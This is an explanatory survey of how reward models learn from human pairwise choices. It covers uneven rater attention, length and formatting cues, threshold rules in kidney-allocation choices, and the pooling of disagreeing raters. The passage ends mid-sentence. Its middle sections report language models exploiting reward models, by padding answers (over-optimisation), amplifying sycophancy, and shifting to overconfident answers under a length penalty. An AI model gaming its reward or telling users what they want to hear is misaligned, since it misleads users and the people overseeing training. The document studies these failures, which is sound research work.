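The true difference is the difference between the scores the rater would give the two answers if she considered everything relevant and applied the intended standard. Attention is a non-negative number that measures how much this difference affects her choice. The default is every influence on her choice that doesn't depend on the true difference, such as a preference for longer answers or for the answer on the left.

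If raters give every pair the same attention and have no default choice, the shortcut does no harm, because it multiplies every score by the same number. If they also give each answer a fixed bonus, say for a familiar layout, the Bradley-Terry model still fits their choices perfectly but includes the bonus in the score. A good fit therefore can't rule out such a shortcut.

Uneven attention causes a different problem. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. B and C might be worded almost identically except that C gives the wrong dose of a medicine, so raters spot the error at once. A is organised differently and is harder to compare with either. With numbers that fit Xing's example, the choices are:

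| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

In every pair, most raters choose the better answer. Yet if the developer collects the same number of choices for each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry model, the second-best answer, B, scores highest at 1.11, compared with 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

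When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the highest score to the answer with the most wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, an average of 64%. B therefore scores higher than A, because raters easily see B's advantage over C but mostly miss A's larger one.

No set of three scores fits these choices. If A scores 0.4 above B and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 2.4 above C and should beat it 92% of the time, not 60%. Training therefore produces compromise scores, which depend on which pairs the developer shows raters most often. If most of the comparisons were between A and B, A would get the highest score.

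With data on all three pairs, a developer could recover the right order by ignoring the scores and looking at which option most raters chose in each pair. This works only because the example has no defaults. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, any scores are compatible with the observed choices. This is the version for comparisons of a general result that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors.

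### When a 50-50 split hides a difference

Suppose raters split evenly between two replies to someone with chest pain. The replies may be equally good, or one may leave out a very important warning without many raters noticing. The true difference in quality is zero in the first case, and raters' attention to it is close to zero in the second. The difference multiplied by attention is therefore about zero in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the replies nearly equal scores.

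More ratings of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of attention times the true difference. If A wins 52.5% of the time and there is no default, that product is 0.1. Raters may be seeing all of a difference of 0.1 or a twentieth of a difference of 2, and a million more ratings would not show which.

Low attention also increases the number of ratings needed to find out which answer is better. Xing derives a minimum for this number, assuming no default. To have at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong answer, a developer needs at least 4 ratings if the product is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. When the product is small, halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum, and if attention is zero, no number of ratings is enough.

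Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-even pairs are the most informative, so developers choosing which pairs to send to raters have reason to collect more ratings on them. But if the split is even because raters can't see the difference, those ratings carry almost no information. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety questions, where a harmful reply may look as good as a harmless one.

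### Evidence for uneven attention

Xing searched votes from Chatbot Arena for signs of choices that can't be explained by giving each language model, rather than each answer, a single score. The data contain 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. After dropping ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

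The method splits the log odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a circular part, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C does better against A than the scores predict. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total. Chance alone produces some circularity, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The circular part averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and a share of 4.2% or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

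The result is less secure than that figure suggests. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and when Xing also included pairs with few votes, it disappeared. The misfit is also tiny in practice, so a single score predicts these votes almost as well as any model could.

Xing calls the finding consistent with uneven attention, but not unique evidence for it. The votes pool many raters and many prompts, and pooling can produce circles even if every rater is fully attentive. If three equal groups of raters rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The analysis also covers only the pairs that the site chose to compare.

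A second study used an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known for every choice. On average, one step of difference added 1.14 to the log odds of a correct choice, but the figure ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. At a difference of one step, the first would be right 61% of the time and the second 94%. This gap could reflect eyesight or effort as much as attention, and the model treats all three alike.

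Response times contained information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave Xing 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much better. The response time gave 0.035 bits about how much better. That is still very little, and the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of response times. The task was symmetrical, so the choice of bar could hardly reveal the size of the difference.

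Each extra second people spent looking at one bar was also associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of real difference. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but notes that people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

### Removing a cue from the score

The simplest remedy is to estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. This assumes that length has no value of its own and that the estimate doesn't include the effects of qualities that often accompany length, such as thoroughness. In the tenancy example, longer answers were better 70% of the time, so subtracting the whole effect would remove some information about quality.

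The estimate of length bias also depends on which answers are used. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested a published method that corrects scores for length after training. On a standard set of prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models, so the method appeared to work. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now tended to give longer answers lower scores, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlations are the ones that affect the trained model.

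Cues are also correlated with one another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If that holds more widely, penalising length will also reward telling people what they want to hear.

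Another approach is to train on pairs built to break the link between a cue and quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with larger drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for answers that agreed with the user.

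The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, which the design makes likely. In the new pairs the cue appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalise the cue rather than ignore it. This is useful for vagueness, which people disliked, but wrong for lists, which they liked. A developer using this method has to decide in advance which cues deserve a penalty and trust the rewriting model to change nothing else.

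Similar pairs can be used for testing alone. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and checks whether the reward model's ranking changes. If no valid rewrite exists, the test records a sensitivity of zero. This is a reasonable way to handle missing data, but it makes a cue appear harmless when it is too entangled with the content to remove.

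### Getting more from raters

Xing recommends recording how long raters take, which many platforms already do. Response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a difference that raters failed to notice, but only if the two take different amounts of time. In the experiment with the bars, people slowed down when the difference was small, but the experiment included nothing like a missing medical warning. A rater who doesn't notice that the warning is missing may decide quickly and confidently. A long delay can also mean that the rater was reading carefully or took a break.

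Helping raters check answers addresses the problem more directly, because it increases their attention. A developer might have an AI system look up facts or point out possible errors. But raters then have to judge the AI's suggestions, and they can take another shortcut by accepting those suggestions without checking them.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how well people check AI suggestions, though for facts rather than preferences. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, described as coming from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions so that they could control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like misprints and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors they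 could catch only by applying the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen.

Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, which led them to reject fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). In Xing's terms, making one answer take more work changed the default. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the errors came from the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of effort. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, so the choice of raters affects the result even when there is a right answer.

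Response time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in this study (correlation below 0.04), though an analysis that controlled for other characteristics found that slower participants were more accurate. A developer who used response times to identify careful raters would have to check that these times predict accuracy on the task at hand.

### Training against a score that contains a shortcut

A reward model that partly measures length may rank ordinary answers quite well, because the longer ones are usually better. Reinforcement learning can break this connection, because a language model can add padding more easily than it can learn more law. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

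Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training starts to increase sycophancy. When a user states a false belief, some of the answers the starting model might give endorse the belief and others don't. If the endorsing answers have a higher average score, the first small step of training makes endorsement more common. This can happen even if the highest-scoring answer corrects the user, because a few clumsy corrections can lower the average for answers that don't endorse the belief. In their computational experiments, such gaps in average score were common and changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

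They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from increasing. To use it, a developer must reliably detect when an answer endorses a mistaken belief, which is hard in exactly the cases where raters were misled.

Correcting one shortcut can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a widely used type of reward model, and in some runs subtracted points for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed where they had been before training. With the largest penalty:

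- The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and neither did sycophancy, to any significant degree.

Their explanation is that the penalty shifted the pressure on the model from writing at length to sounding confident. Hedges add words and reward models tend to score them badly, so under a length penalty a model gains twice by leaving them out. This fits the rise in confidence, but it is less clear that it explains the whole loss of accuracy, since a shorter answer also gives a small model fewer words in which to work towards the right fact. In either case the penalty caused the harm, and a developer who had checked only length and the multiple-choice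 test would have judged it a success.

Tests of the reward model alone can't reveal this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful fix can produce the same results on a fixed set of test answers as one that moves the problem to another cue or one that removes something valuable, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the language model tends to write, and the test set may not contain them. They also cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench produced the weakest trained model.

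They therefore recommend training a language model against the corrected score, or at least using the score to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. They surveyed 30 published fixes and found none with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias rather than moving it to another cue. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved quality, but their developers hadn't tracked the effect on other cues. Even a full set of measurements would miss any cue that nobody had thought to measure.

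## How can a model capture raters who judge by thresholds and simple rules?

People also simplify in ways they can explain and may well stand by, whereas few raters would defend choosing an answer for its length. Someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney may care whether a patient has children to support, but not how many. This is a feature threshold, a point (here, one child) beyond which further differences in a single attribute don't affect the choice.

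Kidney allocation is a good setting for studying such rules. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States need a transplant and there are too few kidneys, so somebody has to choose who gets one. A few facts about each patient are also enough to pose a hard moral question.

### Early models of kidney choices

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted the software that arranges these swaps to break ties in line with people's moral judgements. They asked 100 people which facts about a patient should count, and kept the three most popular kinds: age, health habits and general health. Another 289 people then chose between two patients at a time, covering every possible pairing of eight imaginary patients. The patients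 were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission.

The researchers pooled these choices and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. People picked the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of his comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6%. The fitted scores are almost simple sums of separate effects for age, health and drinking. Heavy drinking lowers a patient's score by between 1.8 and 2.3 points on the log odds scale, whatever his age and general health.

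But each attribute had only two levels, and a straight line can pass through any two points. A rater who cared about every year of age and one who cared only whether a patient was over 65 could have given identical answers. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) later replaced the single set of scores with a range of weightings, because people disagreed, but used the same data and so could not detect thresholds either. Revel and colleagues recorded each feature in Anthropic's chatbot data only as present or absent, so the feature imprints they measured have the same limitation.

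### Twenty interviews

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to describe their rules. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee that sets policy for allocating kidneys. They first said which facts about patients should count, then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs. In the first pair, each patient had the advantage on one of two features that the participant had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and described the patients by years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. These two choices were hard, with participants splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

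Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. Three cared only whether a patient had any dependents. One of them would not compare one child losing a parent with two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing.

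Most participants also ignored working hours altogether, and seven disregarded small differences in features they otherwise thought relevant. One of the seven chose the patient who would gain five more years of life and dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter.

When the remaining features still conflicted, eight participants decided by one prominent feature, and four gave each patient points. One of the four gave one patient three points, for dependents, life expectancy and normal weight, and gave the other patient two, for working hours and waiting time. This participant then added that dependents and life expectancy should count for more anyway.

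The rules sometimes varied from case to case. Two participants thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways. Four changed their minds about a feature's relevance while discussing it. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

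Twenty people making three choices each is too small a sample to show how common any of these rules is, but it is enough to show that the usual model, a sum of features with fixed weights, would misdescribe many of these people.

### Fitting a straight line to a threshold

Suppose a rater cares only whether a patient has any dependents. She chooses a patient with dependents over one without 88% of the time, and is indifferent between a patient with one dependent and a patient with three. A developer assumes that each dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of three kinds of pair: none and one, none and three, and one and three. The best fit is 0.49 points per dependent.

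| Dependents | Rater picks the patient with more | Linear model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 0 and 3 | 88% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 73% |

The model gives the first dependent too little weight and assigns extra dependents a value that the rater doesn't give them. The 0.49 weight also depends on which pairs the developer used. With only the first kind of pair, the weight would be 2, and the model would predict that she picks three dependents over one 98% of the time. With only the second kind, the weight would be 0.67 and the prediction 79%.

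The mistake is in how the developer turned dependents into a score, not in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a patient with no dependents scores 0 and a patient with one or more scores 2, the same formula fits all three rows exactly.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, would not reveal this mistake. The linear model and the correct one rank the same patient higher in each of the first two rows, so both are right 88% of the time there, and no model can beat 50% on the third. Both have an overall accuracy of 75%. A developer would have to compare the predicted probabilities with the actual rates to see that one model is better.

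The mistake changes decisions when features favor different patients. Suppose one patient has three dependents, and a second has one dependent but would gain more extra years of life, an advantage the rater values at 0.5 points. She picks the second patient 62% of the time. The linear model adds almost one point to the first patient's score for the two extra dependents, so it predicts that she will pick the second only 38% of the time. A system that followed the model would give the kidney to the first patient, even though she usually picks the second.

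### The two-stage model

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can learn rules like this from a person's choices. In the first stage, each feature has an "editing rule" that turns its value into points. The points may rise in a straight line, jump at a threshold, level off gradually, or stay at zero if the person ignores the feature. In the second stage, a fixed rule combines the points. In the versions the researchers fitted, this rule compares the patients' total points.

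The algorithm learns how many points each value of a feature earns, and requires only that the points never switch between rising and falling as the value increases. An editing rule can also depend on another feature, called the context. For example, years of life gained might earn points only if the patient has no dependents.

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms about how choices fit together:

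1. It makes no difference which option comes first.
2. The chance of choosing A over C can be worked out from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that would produce that probability. This is a technical condition.
4. The effect of changing two features together can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone.
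5. As a looser alternative to the fourth axiom, this holds only for features outside the context.

They prove that, under the first three axioms, every option has a single score, and the probability of choosing one option over another follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between their scores. The fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate points for each feature. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, the points for one feature can depend on the context. If the editing rules are linear and the curve is logistic, the model becomes logistic regression, which is the linear model in the dependents example.

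The researchers prove that their first three axioms together imply a single hidden utility, although they emphasise that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones and that the second doesn't assume such a utility. The model therefore keeps the central assumption of standard reward modelling, that each option has one score. It is more flexible only about how features produce that score.

### Rules that don't fit

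This matters for tallying, in which a person counts how many features favour each option and ignores by how much. Cousins and colleagues list tallying among the possible rules for the second stage. It fits their general description, which lets the second stage compare two patients feature by feature. But the fitted version adds up points for each patient separately, and this is the same as tallying only if every feature has just two levels after editing. With three levels, tallying can go round in a circle:

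| Patient | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If more is better for every feature, A beats B on dependents and decades gained, B beats C on dependents and waiting, and C beats A on decades gained and waiting. No single score per patient can reproduce these choices.

Disregarding small differences causes a similar problem. Suppose a rater ignores any difference of two years or less in waiting time. Waits of zero and two years must then earn the same points, and so must waits of two and four years. Waits of zero and four years must therefore earn the same points too, even if the rater thinks a four-year difference is important. Seven interviewees disregarded small differences, while only three treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, so the model leaves out one of the more common rules in the interviews.

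The model can represent a rater with a strict order of priorities, such as one who looks at dependents first and uses other features only to break ties. It does this by giving dependents more points than all the other features could add up to.

### How well it predicts choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected to study how stable such judgements are. The first study had 15 people and described each patient by four features, while the second had 40 people and used five features. After removing repeated pairs, the researchers had more than 300 choices per person on average. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the choices for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

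They also simulated 1,000 choices for each of five deciders who followed rules taken from the interviews. One decider preferred any patient with dependents to any patient without, and broke ties by years of life gained, then by waiting time.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% ± 6 | 90% ± 5 | 89% ± 10 |
| Logistic regression | 90% ± 6 | 89% ± 5 | 85% ± 7 |
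| Generalised additive model | 87% ± 9 | 84% ± 11 | 88% ± 8 |
| Decision tree | 83% ± 6 | 79% ± 6 | 82% ± 11 |

These are average accuracies, with standard deviations, for the version of the two-stage model trained to predict probabilities. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds the curves together, much as the two-stage model does.

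The two-stage model clearly beat decision trees on the real choices, but it was no better than logistic regression in the first study and only one point better in the second. The standard deviations describe how much the results varied, so they can't show whether a one-point gain in the average is real. Cousins and colleagues call the accuracy of the two-stage model and logistic regression comparable for every participant.

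The four-point gain on simulated deciders is larger, but most of these deciders used the thresholds and levelling-off that the two-stage model was built to find. A generalised additive model came within one point of the two-stage model. The two-stage model didn't beat its rivals on the one decider that used pure tallying, as one would expect, because tallying can produce circular preferences and the model can't represent them.

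The small gains on real choices don't show that people weigh features linearly. In the dependents example, the linear model badly misdescribed the rater without losing any accuracy. Most features in the real data also had only three levels, which leaves little room for a curve. And people sometimes reverse their own choices, so even a better model may not get much above 90% accuracy.

More flexible models did no better. A Bradley-Terry model that used a small neural network to score patients matched the best result in the first study but reached only 78% in the second and 77% on the simulated deciders. A neural network can learn a threshold on its own, but it may need more than a few hundred choices, and the threshold is then hard to find among its weights. Reward models for chatbots have far more data, but a chatbot's answer doesn't come with a list of five features. Somebody would have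 to choose and measure the features before a model could learn editing rules for them.

### Is the learned rule the rater's own?

Cousins and colleagues call a model "cognitively faithful" if it reproduces the process behind a person's choices as well as the choices themselves. Their main example is a participant in the first study. According to the fitted model, dependents and drinking mattered most to this person and past crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent made much more difference than the second, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

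This description is believable and more detailed than the other models' descriptions. Logistic regression showed which features mattered, but not the threshold or the link between dependents and years of life. But the two-stage model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy (± 5), against 76% (± 4) for logistic regression, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer its description. The patients also had only zero, one or two dependents. With three values, a strict threshold looks much like a value that levels off gradually, though the two could lead to different choices if one patient had six dependents.

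The researchers knew the simulated deciders' rules, so they could check whether the model recovered them. One decider gave a point to the patient with more years of life to gain, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. Its accuracy was 76% (± 2), compared with 74% (± 2) for logistic regression and 68% (± 4) for a decision tree. These figures look low partly because the noise reverses a one-point lead 16% of the time. The method can therefore recover a threshold that exists, at least when the decider's rule is close to the model's form. This doesn't show that real people add up points, because the model will describe anyone's choices as a sum of points.

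Different processes can lead to the same choices. Suppose patients differ in three yes-or-no features. One rater compares two patients on the first feature, moves to the second only if they tie, and to the third only if they tie again. Another rater gives 4 points for the first feature, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, and picks the patient with the higher total. The two raters will always agree, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together, so no number of choices between such patients would reveal which rater used which method.

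Cousins and colleagues prove that the general two-stage form can fit every possible pattern of choices if the combining rule can be any function of the difference between two scores. This holds as long as the order of presentation doesn't matter and the options can be listed. The proof gives the options scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every difference between two of these scores identifies the pair it came from (6 can only be 8 minus 2), so the combining rule can be set to return the observed choice for each pair. The claim that the model describes how people think therefore depends on the axioms.

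But the researchers say that the axioms describe how a person would ideally want to decide if nothing got in the way. They accept that people sometimes violate the axioms, and ask whether excluding these violations aligns an AI system with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it. Either aim may be worthwhile, but only the first would be faithful to how people think.

### Evidence beyond the choices

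Some new questions could separate rules that fit the old choices equally well. For example, a developer could ask raters to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with six. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to fill in a missing value that would make two patients equal, such as how many extra years of life a patient with one dependent would need to tie with a patient who has three. A rater with the any-or-none rule should answer zero.

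Response times could help distinguish the two raters who always agree. The one with the list can stop as soon as she finds a difference, so she should be quickest when the patients differ on her first feature. The one who adds up points has to check every feature each time. Cousins and colleagues included a model that uses response times, and it predicted choices about as accurately as the others (89% and 88% in the two studies). But they only compared it with the other models and didn't use it to check the rules they had learned.

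A developer can also ask the rater how she decides. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes and then described how they had chosen. They compared these descriptions with the process they inferred from the choices using a computational model. Accuracy varied a lot between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

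This is more encouraging than Wu's finding that raters will explain choices they never made between chatbot replies. But Wu's raters explained single choices between unfamiliar texts, while these participants described how they generally chose. The agreement between a participant's description and the inferred process is also weaker evidence if several processes would have fitted the choices equally well.

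In the kidney interviews, asking people directly about their strategies worked less well than listening to them reason about particular patients. Many participants thought "give each feature a weight" best described their approach, but they could say only which features weighed more, not give numerical weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Cousins and colleagues did not interview the people whose rules they inferred, and they name user studies as a next step.

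### Would the rater stand by her rule?

Even if the model has found the rule a rater uses, a developer still has to decide whether a system should follow it or treat it as a simplification that the rater would give up if she thought harder.

The participant who refused to weigh one child's loss against two had a moral reason for the threshold. Replacing it with a steady increase per dependent would attribute to this participant a view they had considered and rejected. Other participants used non-medical features only to break ties, because they thought giving these features more weight would be unfair to some patients. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should capture people's rules of thumb as well as their deliberate reasoning, and leave out only the noise in how people apply rules they have thought through.

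On the other hand, psychologists often define heuristics as rules that ignore some of the information. In the definition that Cousins and colleagues quote, the purpose is to decide more quickly, with less effort or more accurately. Several interviewees seem to have used their rules mainly to get through a hard choice. One picked the patient with more years to live "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another reasoned that ten more years would let a patient's child grow up, chose that patient, and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Some suspected that being parents had biased their judgments about features such as dependents, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective, but a system that copied their rules would also copy any such bias.

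The threshold for waiting time is different because it depends on a fact, namely how long patients can expect to live on dialysis. If better dialysis doubled their life expectancy, people who start counting waiting time at five years would presumably want to start later, but a system that had learned the five-year threshold as a value would keep applying it.

Repeated choices don't settle the matter either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed kidney choices from 404 people, who made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions. Over time, some people's choices came to depend on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of reading about eight features per patient. The researchers think a system should adapt to the first kind of change and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but they acknowledge that methods based on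 choices alone are poor at showing how and why people change.

Explicit rules are useful partly because a developer can show them to the rater. She can look at a case where a rule decides who gets the kidney and say whether she accepts the result. For this, the model only has to describe her choices correctly, even if it doesn't copy her thinking. Logistic regression also produces weights she can read, but in the dependents example the developer would be asking her to approve a value of 0.49 points per child that she never held.

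The rater may still form her answer only when she is asked. Two of the interviewees changed their minds about whether dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. If a rater rejects her own rule after seeing it written down, the developer has to decide whether to train on the hundreds of choices that support the rule or on her one considered statement against it.

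## What does a single score represent when raters disagree?

The two-stage model describes one rater at a time, but chatbot developers usually pool many raters' judgements and fit one score per answer, as if a single person had made every choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. When raters want different things, this user's preferences can differ from both the majority's preferences and the average of all raters' preferences.

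### The average win rate

Suppose a user asks whether he should leave a secure job to start a business. Reply A encourages him, reply B sets out the risks and benefits, and reply C advises him to stay. Sixty percent of raters rank the replies A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 40% rank them B, C, A, because they think encouraging him is the worst response.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
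|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If a developer collects the same number of choices for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model assigns scores of about 1.5 to B, 1.2 to A and 0 to C. It predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% of them actually choose A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when ratings are pooled, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs. The proof assumes that the model can give every option any score, which a neural network can do only approximately. The result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions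 they followed.

The Borda count can rank an option second even when it beats every rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failing, and argues that every method of learning from preferences is a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

B's win may not be a mistake, though. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 9. B then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. But if the majority values B at 1 instead of 9, B's average drops to 4.6 and A is the better reply. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which reply would serve people better.

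The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the majority's favourite, A, would win. Raters who know that their answers train a system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Which pairs raters see

Uneven attention or disagreement among raters can produce choices that no single set of scores fits. The resulting scores then depend on how often raters see each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the job example, even if every rater's preferences stay the same, A and B tie when the developer shows that pair twice as often as each of the others,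 and A comes first when the developer shows it three times as often.

When raters disagree, which answer scores highest can depend on how often other answers are sampled, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups of raters who disagree about two answers. One of the two ranks first when a third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and the other ranks first when the third makes up 4%. The two answers are almost tied in this example, so a small change can reverse their order.

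Their second example concerns summaries. One third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and the medium one is worth 1, but the medium one gets the highest score because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each of the others. A reward model can therefore give its highest score to a reply that hardly any raters feel strongly about.

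A perfect fit doesn't prove that raters agree, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from two sources. A developer gets such data by taking every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write an answer, regardless of what raters would have thought of it.

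### Strong and weak preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developers ask students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and value a reply without this information 1 point more, while the other 20% value a reply with it 10 points more. Averaged over all students, the reply with the information is worth 1.2 points more. But if each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, that reply wins only about 42% of the time, and its fitted score is 0.34 points lower than the other reply's.

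This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A student who values the grant information at 10 points picks it almost every time, but a student who values it at 5 does too, so the stronger preference hardly affects the pooled win rate. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the pooled fit as implicitly re-weighting individuals. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes good, since a system that catered to the most extreme people could be dangerous.

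The developers couldn't discover the problem from these data, because the reply with the grant would also win 42% of the time if every student preferred the reply without it by 0.34 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model does recover it if raters' departures from the average behave like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because people disagree about it much more than about other content.

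Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average value can be lost when raters disagree. Suppose each person values answers between 0 and 1, makes one comparison, and has log odds of 10 of choosing the better answer when the values differ by 1. Every training method then has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average value. Standard reward modelling has a worse guarantee, particularly when training must also keep the language model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value a typical chatbot loses.

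Asking each person more than once helps. If the students judged the same two replies twice, they would pick the grant both times in 26% of cases if they were divided as described, and in 17% if they all had the same mild preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by average value. In one of their methods, a rater who picks an option W times out of d contributes

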